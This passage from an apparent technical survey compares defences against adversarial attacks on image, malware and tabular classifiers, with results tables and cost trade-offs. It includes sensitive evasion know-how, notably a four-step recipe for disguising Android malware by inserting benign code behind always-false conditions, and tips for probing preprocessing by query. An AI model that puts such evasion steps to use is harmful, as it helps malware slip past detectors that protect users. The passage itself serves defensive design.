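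Resizing images before classification hinders an attacker only until they work out the preprocessing. Many systems use the same few standard sizes, and an attacker can test a guess by submitting two different images that should become identical after resizing. If the classifier's outputs differ, the guess is wrong. Once the attacker knows the final size, they can concentrate on changes that survive the resizing.

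Simple preprocessing also hinders some query attacks less than others. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label. It starts with a large change to the input that fools the model, then gradually shrinks the change. Its developers argue that such attacks cope better with simple defences than attacks that use gradients or scores. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly says that attackers without access to the model can break most defences based on quantisation, filters and transformations.

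Random purification adds noise to the classifier's scores, so a difference between two images' scores may come from the noise rather than the attacker's change. The attacker can repeat each query and average the scores, but with 20 repeats, an attack that normally takes 5,000 queries would need 100,000. Rate limits slow this down further. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries at one per minute take about a week, so 100,000 would take about ten weeks. An attacker with several accounts can go faster.

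### When preprocessing is worth adding

Preprocessing is most useful when the designer can't retrain the classifier and the attacker has little access to the system. In that case, a step that needs little computing, such as JPEG compression, may justify losing a few points of accuracy on clean inputs, especially when combined with query limits. The designer should treat it as a way to slow attackers down and assume that most of the benefit will disappear if someone discovers how it works. Resizing and cropping that the system already performs add no computing, and there is no reason to publish the details.

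If the designer can retrain the classifier and expects ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training is the better choice. It gives higher robust accuracy than DiffPure and needs only one pass through the classifier for each image. A diffusion purifier is better when the attack could take several forms, a suitable generative model already exists, and the system can take seconds to make each decision. With that much computing available, denoised smoothing is also worth considering for its guarantee against small ℓ2 changes.

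A purifier can also go in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that this combination was more robust than either part alone, but they tested it with the adjoint method. Before adopting the combination, a designer should attack both the full system and the classifier alone with the best available gradients, and keep the purifier only if the full system does better.

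## Choosing models for malware, fraud and other tabular data

Researchers tested nearly all the designs described so far on images, where an attacker can change any pixel a little and still have a valid image. A malware detector or credit-scoring model instead receives a row of features, such as the libraries a program imports or an applicant's income, and many combinations of values are impossible. In the *TabularBench* datasets (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), for example, a web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it, and a network packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes. Some features are also harder to change than others. A loan applicant can change some entries on the form, but not the 19 features that the lender controls. A norm budget treats all features alike, so it describes such an attacker poorly.

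### Attacking the program instead of its features

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the object z, such as an app, from its feature vector φ(z). In an image classifier, the attacker can follow gradients back to the pixels. For software, the mapping φ usually has no inverse and no derivative. An attacker may know which feature values would fool the model and still not know how to write a program that has them. The attacker must therefore change the program itself, subject to four constraints:

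- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, for instance by adding code.
- The malware must still do its job.
- The result must look like a normal program to someone who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Adding code for one harmless-looking feature usually adds others too, and some of these may make the program look more suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. Their attack on Android malware detectors takes them into account:

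1. Find the 500 features that count most strongly towards a "harmless" verdict. For each, cut five working pieces of code that contain it out of harmless apps.
2. Record every feature that each piece would add, and discard pieces that look malicious overall.
3. Choose pieces in order of how much they lower the malware's score, until the detector would clear it. No piece may add more than one permission, or any that Android classes as dangerous.
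4. Insert the chosen pieces behind conditions that are always false but hard for analysis tools to resolve. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before.

### Linear models with evenly spread weights

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector that extracts features from an Android app without running it. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. DREBIN's classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and flags the app if the total is above a threshold.

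If a few weights are very large, changing a few features is enough to evade the model. An attacker who changes K features can lower the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, therefore limited every weight during training. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in their version, Sec-SVM. An app that scores 5 above the threshold could evade the ordinary SVM with two changes, but would need at least ten to evade Sec-SVM.

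The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were both set to flag 1% of harmless apps. The attacker knew the model and could add and remove features. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. It also has to use many more features, because it spreads the weights instead of relying on a few decisive features.

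The advantage disappeared when Pierazzi and colleagues modified real apps. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and their attacker knew the model's weights. Except for apps on which the code-insertion tool crashed, every modified app evaded its detector, whether the ordinary SVM or Sec-SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but one piece of code can add many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

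Sec-SVM also detected less unmodified malware in this experiment. It caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 (90%). Part of this difference may come from different false-positive rates, since each model used its own default threshold.

### Tree ensembles and exact verification

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a feature is below 5, and gives the value stored at the leaf it reaches. A random forest combines many trees trained separately. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Simonetto and colleagues note that such models often outperform deep networks on tabular data.

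A tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't attack it. This is no more protection than gradient masking is for a neural network. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest change that fools an ensemble. They translate the model into an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, then give it to a standard solver:

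1. Create a yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees. Require the answers to be consistent, so that a feature below 3 is also below 5.
2. Create a variable for each leaf. Require exactly one active leaf per tree, in agreement with the answers on the path to it.
3. Require the sum of the active leaves' values to cross the decision threshold.
4. Minimise the distance between the original input and the altered one.

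If the solver finishes, no change smaller than the one it found can fool the model. This gives an exact radius for the input, whereas the certificates for Lipschitz networks give only a lower bound. The designer can add rules about valid inputs, for example that exactly one of several categories applies. But the problem is NP-complete, so the solver may take too long on a large model.

In a test on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, two tree ensembles, boosted trees and random forests, were among the most accurate of seven models, but fooling them took the smallest changes under all four distance measures. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them because the solver found the smallest possible changes for the trees, while the attacks on the neural network and one SVM were only approximate. Results on images are also weak evidence about security data, where the attacker can't change every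 feature freely.

### Choosing splits that survive small changes

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) changes how a decision tree chooses its splits. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. Robust training assumes that an attacker can move any example within ε of the threshold to the other side, then picks the split with the best worst-case score. In the paper's ten-point example, the ordinary split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can make all ten wrong because every point is close enough to the boundary to be moved across it. A split on the other feature classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does.

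Checking every combination of moved examples would take too much computing, so for boosted trees the method checks only four cases: the examples near the threshold all stay where they are, all end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all switch sides. The table compares ordinary and robust boosted trees. The last two columns give the average ℓ∞ change that a query-based attack needed, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

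| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Spam web pages | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| cod-rna (genetic sequences) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

The benefit is largest on images. On spam pages, the change needed to evade the model doubled for a loss of 0.9 points of accuracy, while on cod-rna it grew by 17% for a loss of 8.5 points. The query-based attack can overstate robustness. Against an ordinary model that separates 2s from 6s, the attack needed an average change of 0.168, but the exact solver found that 0.064 was enough. The solver ran out of time on the spam and HIGGS models.

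Chen and colleagues use the same limit, ε, on changes to every feature, which suits pixels better than bank records. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), a later method called TREANT lets the designer write rules for what the attacker can change, but it takes longer to train. GROOT trains faster than TREANT and accepts a separate limit for each feature. Vos and Verwer introduced it in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), with a setting for how much weight to give attackers relative to ordinary users.

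The limits on an attacker's changes need to match the real threat, because robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on examples in which an attacker had changed up to 28 pixels by any amount. The trees then resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other model in the study, but they became easier to fool with smaller total changes spread over more pixels.

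### Monotone classifiers

Malware authors can easily add things to a program, but removing things may break it. A monotone classifier makes use of this difference. If x ≤ x′ means that no feature in x′ is lower than in x, the classifier must satisfy

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Adding features can then never lower the malware score.

Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features. E means the program overwrites many files, R means it starts automatically with the computer, and P means it imports a printing library. Printing is more common in harmless programs, so an ordinary model might use the score 3E + 2R − 3P and flag any program scoring at least 3. A monotone model can't give P a negative weight, so its score might be 3E + 2R. The threshold would then have to rise to 4 to avoid flagging photo editors, which overwrite many files and can print.

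| Program | E, R, P | Ordinary model | Monotone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1, 1, 0 | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Same ransomware, printing library added | 1, 1, 1 | 2, missed | 5, flagged |
| Same ransomware, automatic start removed | 1, 0, 0 | 3, flagged | 3, missed |
| Photo editor | 1, 0, 1 | 0, cleared | 3, cleared |

The monotone model blocks the second row's attack and every other attack that only adds features. Attackers can still evade it by removing features, as in the third row. That row also shows why a monotone model tends to detect less malware than a non-monotone one at the same false-positive rate. Ransomware that doesn't start automatically would have the same features without any attack, and the monotone model would miss it because it can't treat the absence of a printing library as evidence of malware.

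*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. It used XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, which can prevent the branch for a higher feature value from giving a lower prediction. A sum of such trees is also monotone.

They first decided which features an attacker could easily change in only one direction. They kept library imports, file operations and Windows registry changes, because an attacker can add these freely but may not be able to remove them without breaking the malware. A signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they used a feature that is 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. This left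 about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

Across five test periods, the monotone model detected an average of 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false-positive rate. An ordinary model with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues attribute the loss of about 13 points to making the model secure. But they never trained an ordinary model on the smaller set of features, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from monotonicity and how much from dropping half the features.

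A designer can recover most of the loss by flagging a program if either model flags it. One such combination, with stricter thresholds for both models, detected 72.9% of malware at a 1.1% false-positive rate. The monotone model caught 55.9% at its stricter threshold, and attackers can't evade that model by adding features. When used without the other model, it caught 61.6% in the same test period at the same 1.1% false-positive rate. Compared with the monotone model alone, the combination therefore detects about 11 percentage points more malware when nobody attacks, but the share protected against added features is about 6 points lower.

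Microsoft also describes monotonic models as a defence against attackers who add harmless features to malware, and notes that attackers must remove malicious features to evade these models. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. New log entries can raise the malware score but never lower it, so a detector on a user's computer can flag a program before it finishes running.

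Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker might also get around monotonicity by adding a small amount of malicious code to a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to malware. Monotonicity protects only against additions to a program that the model already detects, and the new app may never have had enough suspicious features to be detected. They left testing this attack to future work.

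### Detection rates as malware changes

Malware also changes over time even when nobody targets a particular model. Incer and colleagues trained both models on scans from before 22 March 2013, then tested them on later programs without retraining. The false-positive rates are in brackets.

| Programs scanned from | Monotone model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 57.1% (1.0%) | 68.1% (0.9%) |
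| 18 November 2013 | 54.5% (4.6%) | 67.5% (5.7%) |
| 3 February 2014 | 49.4% (9.1%) | 58.0% (9.6%) |
| 3 June 2014 | 44.3% (4.6%) | 46.6% (3.8%) |

Within eleven months, the false-positive rate grew about ninefold for the monotone model and about tenfold for the ordinary one, so monotonicity gave little protection against this drift. After retraining on data up to June 2014, the monotone model detected 57.2% of malware and the ordinary model 76.9%, with false-positive rates back near 1%. Going just over fourteen months without retraining lowered the ordinary model's detection rate by 30 percentage points, more than twice the average reduction from choosing the monotone model.

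These rates describe malware and detectors from more than a decade ago, so they are a poor guide to how a current product would perform. They do show that comparing models requires training them on older programs and testing them on newer ones. Pierazzi and colleagues split their apps at random instead, to separate the effect of their attack from that of drift.

### Deep tabular networks

Simonetto and colleagues compared five deep networks for tabular data on five tasks. Their attack combines a gradient method that penalises broken constraints with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. An altered row counts as a successful attack only if it satisfies every constraint and stays within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original. The table gives robust accuracy for three of the tasks, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training.

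| Network | Phishing addresses | Credit scoring | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9%, 56.7% | 7.9%, 70.3% | 45.9%, 65.1% |
| RLN | 10.8%, 56.2% | 0.0%, 63.0% | 60.9%, 66.6% |
| VIME | 49.5%, 69.8% | 2.4%, 10.4% | 50.3%, 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0%, 90.0% | 53.6%, 12.1% | 50.3%, 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0%, 91.8% | 0.4%, 0.0% | 5.3%, 58.4% |

Architecture and training both have large effects on tabular data. On phishing addresses, adversarial training added between 20 and 81 points, but the adversarially trained networks still differed from one another by up to 36 points. Well-trained image networks of similar size usually differ by only a few points. The ranking of architectures on phishing addresses is almost reversed on credit scoring, so the best architecture also depends on the task.

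Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training helped in all cases, but their results include several declines in robustness. The largest was for STG on credit scoring, where accuracy on unaltered rows also fell, from 66.4% to 15.6%. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered rows fell from 67.4% to zero. Training evidently failed for both networks, so unsuitable training settings may explain part of the apparent effect of architecture.

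The high scores need checking too. An accuracy of zero on a two-class task suggests that the figures cover only the class an attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing addresses. A network could then score well by flagging almost everything, and the main results give no false-positive rates. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that retraining malware classifiers on adversarial examples had drastically increased false positives in earlier work. Its own method keeps false positives low by limiting the attacker to small changes in a PDF's internal structure.

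*TabularBench* also includes a malware task, on which every network kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, even with ordinary training. This may be due more to the small attack budget, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, than to the networks. If yes-or-no features are scaled from 0 to 1, adding a single library import is an ℓ2 change of 1, twice the budget, and an attacker like the one in Pierazzi and colleagues' study adds many features at once.

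Testing with constraints can change which model looks best. With ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relationship between robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints and robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Adding synthetic rows to adversarial training helped in 16 of 20 combinations of network and task, though no method of generating them was always best. The researchers didn't attack any tree ensembles, so their results don't show whether a designer should replace one with a deep network.

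### Why the choice of features comes first

If an attacker can set every feature freely, no model helps. The attacker can give malware exactly the same features as a harmless program, and any model must then flag both or clear both. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who imitated harmless apps. After many changes, malware and harmless apps had such similar features that the researchers thought no learning method could have separated them accurately. They concluded that the weakness may lie in the features rather than the classifier.

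The attack on DREBIN shows the same problem. DREBIN's features come from code that doesn't have to run, so an attacker can add them without affecting the malware. Spreading the weights across features only meant that the attacker had to add more of them. Code behind a condition that is always false would not affect a detector that records what a program does when it runs. The attacker would have to add code that runs, which is harder to do without disrupting the malware.

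Dropping every feature that an attacker can manipulate isn't a good solution. Demontis and colleagues trained a Sec-SVM using only the app's manifest, a file of declarations such as permissions, because an attacker can't easily remove those features. Even without an attack, it detected significantly less malware than the version trained on all the features, whereas switching from an ordinary SVM to Sec-SVM on the same features had lowered detection only slightly.

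How a designer calculates a feature can matter as much as what it measures. Incer and colleagues replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra activity can switch on but not off. Extra activity can, however, lower a proportion. In fraud detection, for example, a thief can lower the share of large payments on a stolen card by making many small purchases, but the number of large payments stays the same.

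## Weighing robustness against accuracy and computing cost

Nearly every design described so far loses accuracy on clean inputs, needs more computing, or both. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends mainly on how often attacks happen, and a short calculation gives the break-even attack rate. Waiting for better methods that avoid the loss makes sense only if the loss isn't inherent in the problem.

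### Whether the accuracy loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these d features is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

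An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift each mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and a classifier that relies on their average is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 1 − δ clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most

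δ · p/(1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the first feature. At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The limit exists because some attacked inputs look just like clean inputs with the other label. After the attack, a typical input with label 1 has a first feature of 1 and weak features that point to −1. Clean inputs with label −1 look the same whenever their first feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The classifier has to give both kinds the same answer, so it can be right about the attacked ones only by being wrong about the rare clean ones. The attacked kind is 19 times as common, hence the factor of 19. More training data can't help, because it wouldn't make the two kinds distinguishable.

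Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are far enough apart to avoid this conflict. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10's training set was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. The test images were at least 0.220 away from training images of other classes. Classes in three other datasets were also far enough apart after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. If every pair of classes is at least twice the attack budget apart, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy must exist. Yang and colleagues prove this with a score based on the distance to each class, much like the one in the section on Lipschitz networks.

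"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" attributes the accuracy loss of robust networks to training methods that either don't make the network smooth enough or don't carry over well to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for TRADES and one other robust method.

The separation test is weaker evidence than it seems, because two images pass if just one of their 3,072 values differs enough. Data from the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass too, even though the trade-off on that task is provable. In a sample of 50,000 points with the settings above, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while 2ε is only 0.12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover the images in the datasets and don't guarantee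 perfect accuracy on all future images. An attack within the budget can also change what a picture shows, as Bartoldson and colleagues found when they had people check attacked CIFAR-10 images.

A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of tasks in which the sign of one input value always gives the label. A linear classifier can use that value to get every test example right, but an attacker can flip the sign with a small change. A robust classifier has to compute the label from the other values, and the label can be any function of them. With 30 such values, each 1 or −1, there are about a billion combinations, and the training examples contain no information about the labels of the combinations they leave out.

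In practice, at least part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. Extra training data made one WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench almost 9 points more robust and raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Larger networks have also improved both robustness and clean accuracy. This fits Nakkiran's proposal, described in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), that accuracy falls because the networks can't represent complex enough functions. When training data is very scarce, adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues found on MNIST. But the trade-off remains, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes it as hard to handle.

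### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of 186 RobustBench models with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture, and with the best ordinary model on the same dataset. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

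| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary ones, but 94 of the matches are proxies, such as an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16 models. Only ten of the CIFAR-100 models have an exact match, so the accuracy gap on that dataset is especially uncertain. The study's tables are more reliable than some of its figure captions. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, although the average in the tables is 87.49%.

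These averages overstate how much accuracy a designer would lose with a current model, because they include many early and unsuccessful models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about 2 points below the median ordinary network that Bunzel used for matching. By the same rough comparison, the gap is about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 on ImageNet.

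Differences in training also bias the comparison in the other direction, probably making the gap look smaller than it is. Many of the ordinary networks were trained with their original recipes, while the best robust models had millions of synthetic images and much longer training. An ordinary network with the same extra data and training time would probably be more accurate.

The loss on CIFAR-100 may be larger because its classes are harder to tell apart and each has a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 undefended ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve for ℓ∞ attacks, the change an attacker needs is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The study suggests that a model has to be sensitive to small differences to distinguish similar classes, such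 as dog breeds, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity.

A gap of a few points in accuracy can also mean many more errors. The WideResNet-94-16 at the top of RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. A user who never faces an attack would therefore see nearly thirteen times as many mistakes with the robust model.

### How often attacks must happen for robustness to pay

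Suppose attackers alter a share α of the inputs. A model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − α) · clean accuracy + α · robust accuracy.

Write Δclean for the clean accuracy lost by choosing the robust model and Δrobust for the accuracy gained under attack. The robust model makes fewer errors overall when

α > Δclean / (Δclean + Δrobust).

The table applies this to four CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. One column compares them with the undefended WideResNet-28-10, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, and the other with the best ordinary model in *VanillaBench*, at 99.5%. Both calculations assume the ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image.

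| Robust model | Clean | Robust | Break-even α, against 94.78% | Break-even α, against 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% | 11.3% | 17.2% |
| Five-layer network, certified | 44.73% | 32.24% | 60.8% | 62.9% |

The threshold for the WideResNet-94-16 is five times higher when it is compared with the best ordinary model than when it is compared with the undefended WideResNet-28-10. The right comparison is with the model the designer would otherwise deploy. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, the best ordinary model, which is 99.5% accurate on unaltered inputs, makes errors on about 1.5% of all inputs, and the WideResNet-94-16 on 6.5%. If they alter 10%, the error rates are about 10.5% and 8.3%, so the robust model makes fewer errors.

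The threshold can be much higher on other datasets. Bunzel's averages for accuracy under attack and for accuracy lost relative to a matched network give a threshold of about 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100. Better-than-average models would have lower thresholds.

The calculation assumes that all errors cost the same, which is rarely true in security. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

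α > Δclean / (Δclean + k · Δrobust).

With k = 10, the WideResNet-94-16's threshold against the 99.5% model falls from 7.3% to about 0.8%. A designer without a reliable estimate of α can still use this formula to check whether any plausible combination of α and k would justify the robust model.

The rule also assumes that every attacker uses a full-strength, white-box attack. Real attacks are often much weaker, as the tests with stickers on road signs showed. Suppose the 99.5% model kept 60% accuracy under the attacks it met, and the WideResNet-94-16 kept 85%. The robust model's advantage under attack would then be only 25 points, and the threshold would rise to about 19%. The designer should use accuracies measured under the expected attack, but keep the full-strength figures in mind in case attackers improve.

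Attackers may also choose their targets. The WideResNet-94-16 fails on about 26% of attacked images, so an attacker who can try five unrelated images has a 78% chance of fooling it at least once. If the attacker needs only one success, as when someone wants to get any one of several banned pictures past a filter, robust accuracy overstates the protection. The share of inputs that are attacked can also change. People may attack an undefended model more often once they learn that it is easy to fool, and past attack rates would then understate the benefit of a robust model.

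A designer can use the same formula to choose between two robust models. RobustBench lists another WideResNet-28-10 with 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. It beats the one in the table unless attackers alter more than about 28% of inputs, although it ranks nine places lower on the leaderboard.

Some recent gains in robustness look less useful by this test. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of existing robust networks with one that measures the distance from an image's features to a typical example of each class. This raised the WideResNet-94-16's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The change improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 44% of inputs. The new layer also masks gradients, as Wang acknowledges, so he had to test it with an attack he designed. A gain of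 similar size from MeanSparse disappeared under a better attack.

### Computing for training and for each prediction

Adversarial training needs a lot of computing once, during training, while purification and smoothing need it for every image. The table compares adversarial training with ordinary training, and the other two with a single pass through the classifier.

| Design | Training | Each prediction |
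|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the same network | about 10 times as much with ten attack steps | 1 pass |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of WideResNet-28-10 | over 7 times as much per image | over 7 times as much |
| Lipschitz network | extra work to prepare the weights at each update | usually 1 pass |
| Randomised smoothing | ordinary training on noisy images | about 100 passes, or 100,000 to certify a radius |
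| DiffPure | none, given a suitable diffusion model | about 190 times the classifier's own time |

In a system that makes many predictions, adversarial training soon uses less computing in total than DiffPure. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 epochs means processing 10 million images. An ordinary training step takes about as much computing as three forward passes, so a tenfold increase adds about 27 passes per image, or 270 million in total. DiffPure adds roughly 190 passes' worth of time to every prediction, so it would exceed that total after about 1.4 million predictions. The training recipes behind the highest scores process many more images, so DiffPure would take more predictions to exceed their computing.

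Enlarging the network adds to both costs. The WideResNet-94-16 scores 1.5 points higher on clean accuracy and 6 points higher on robust accuracy than the WideResNet-28-10 in the break-even table. Its depth and width suggest that it needs about ten times as many operations per image. That may be acceptable for a few thousand images a day on a server, but not for video on a battery-powered camera.

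Several methods greatly reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. "Free" adversarial training uses each gradient computation twice, once to improve the attack and once to update the network. YOPO confines most of the attack's computation to the network's first layer. The table shows RobustBench's results for both methods and for standard adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, all on a WideResNet-34-10.

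| Training method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| "Free" | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| YOPO | 87.20% | 44.83% |

These methods gave up little or nothing compared with the standard training of their time. But the much smaller PreActResNet-18 in the break-even table, which was trained for a long time on synthetic images, is over 13 points more robust than any model trained with them. Long training is therefore the better choice for anyone with enough computing power, and the faster methods are most useful for early experiments or very small computing budgets.

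Starting from an adversarially pretrained network also saves computing. These networks did best in the five-epoch tests in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. With ten attack steps, those five epochs take about as much computing as 50 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

A designer who needs a small model can compress a large robust one. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, which saves storage. It saves time only if the hardware can skip the zeros, or if the designer removes whole channels or layers.

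RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists two pruned networks. HYDRA, a WideResNet-28-10, has 88.98% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. An unpruned network of the same architecture, also trained with extra data and published a year earlier, has 89.69% and 59.53%. If the two had similar training, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 2.4. The other pruned network, a ResNet-18, has 87.32% clean accuracy and 40.41% robust accuracy, far below the 52.48% robust accuracy of a later unpruned ResNet-18. The table doesn't give the share of weights removed, so neither result shows how much a designer can safely prune. These networks date from 2020 and 2021, and newer training methods may give different results.

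Quantisation stores weights, and often the values passed between layers, with fewer bits. Going from 32 to 8 bits shrinks the 36 million weights of a WideResNet-28-10 from about 146 to 36 megabytes. No model in RobustBench's table is labelled as quantised, so a designer has to measure how quantisation affects robustness. Rounding the values between layers masks gradients, so the tester should use BPDA and also attack the quantised model with adversarial examples made on the full-precision version.

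Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, describe a robust version called RSLAD. Write S for the student's output probabilities and T for the teacher's. For each training image x, the attack looks for a change δ that makes S(x + δ) differ as much as possible from T(x). The student then minimises

(1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)),

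where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α here sets the weight on attacked images. Both terms use the teacher's answer for the unaltered image. This answer can be more informative than the bare label, for instance by showing that a picture of a cat looks somewhat like a dog.

The table compares training with and without a teacher on CIFAR-10. For RSLAD, the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

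| Student | Parameters | Method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | TRADES, no teacher | 84.7% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | RSLAD | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 24.9 million | ProARD | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.2 million | TRADES, no teacher | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 4.2 million | RSLAD | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| MobileNetV3 variant | 5.3 million | ProARD | 80.6% | 50.9% |

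Without a teacher, MobileNetV3's accuracy is 4.7 points lower than the ResNet-50's on clean inputs and 4.0 points lower under attack. With RSLAD, the gaps are 4.8 and 2.1 points. Distillation therefore recovered about half of the robustness lost by using the smaller model, but none of the clean accuracy. RSLAD's gain of 1.9 points for MobileNetV3 is a little outside the sampling interval of about ±1.4, while ProARD's further 0.4 points could easily be chance. Accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be lower for all six models.

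ProARD's main purpose is to avoid training a separate student for every device. It trains one large network containing more than 10¹⁹ possible smaller ones, which share its weights. Mousavi and colleagues first train the largest version with TRADES for 300 epochs. They then train smaller versions by distillation in three stages of 120 epochs, varying first the width, then the depth as well, and finally the number of channels inside each block. When they picked students of all sizes at random from the start, even the most accurate student was about 13 points less accurate than a ResNet-50.

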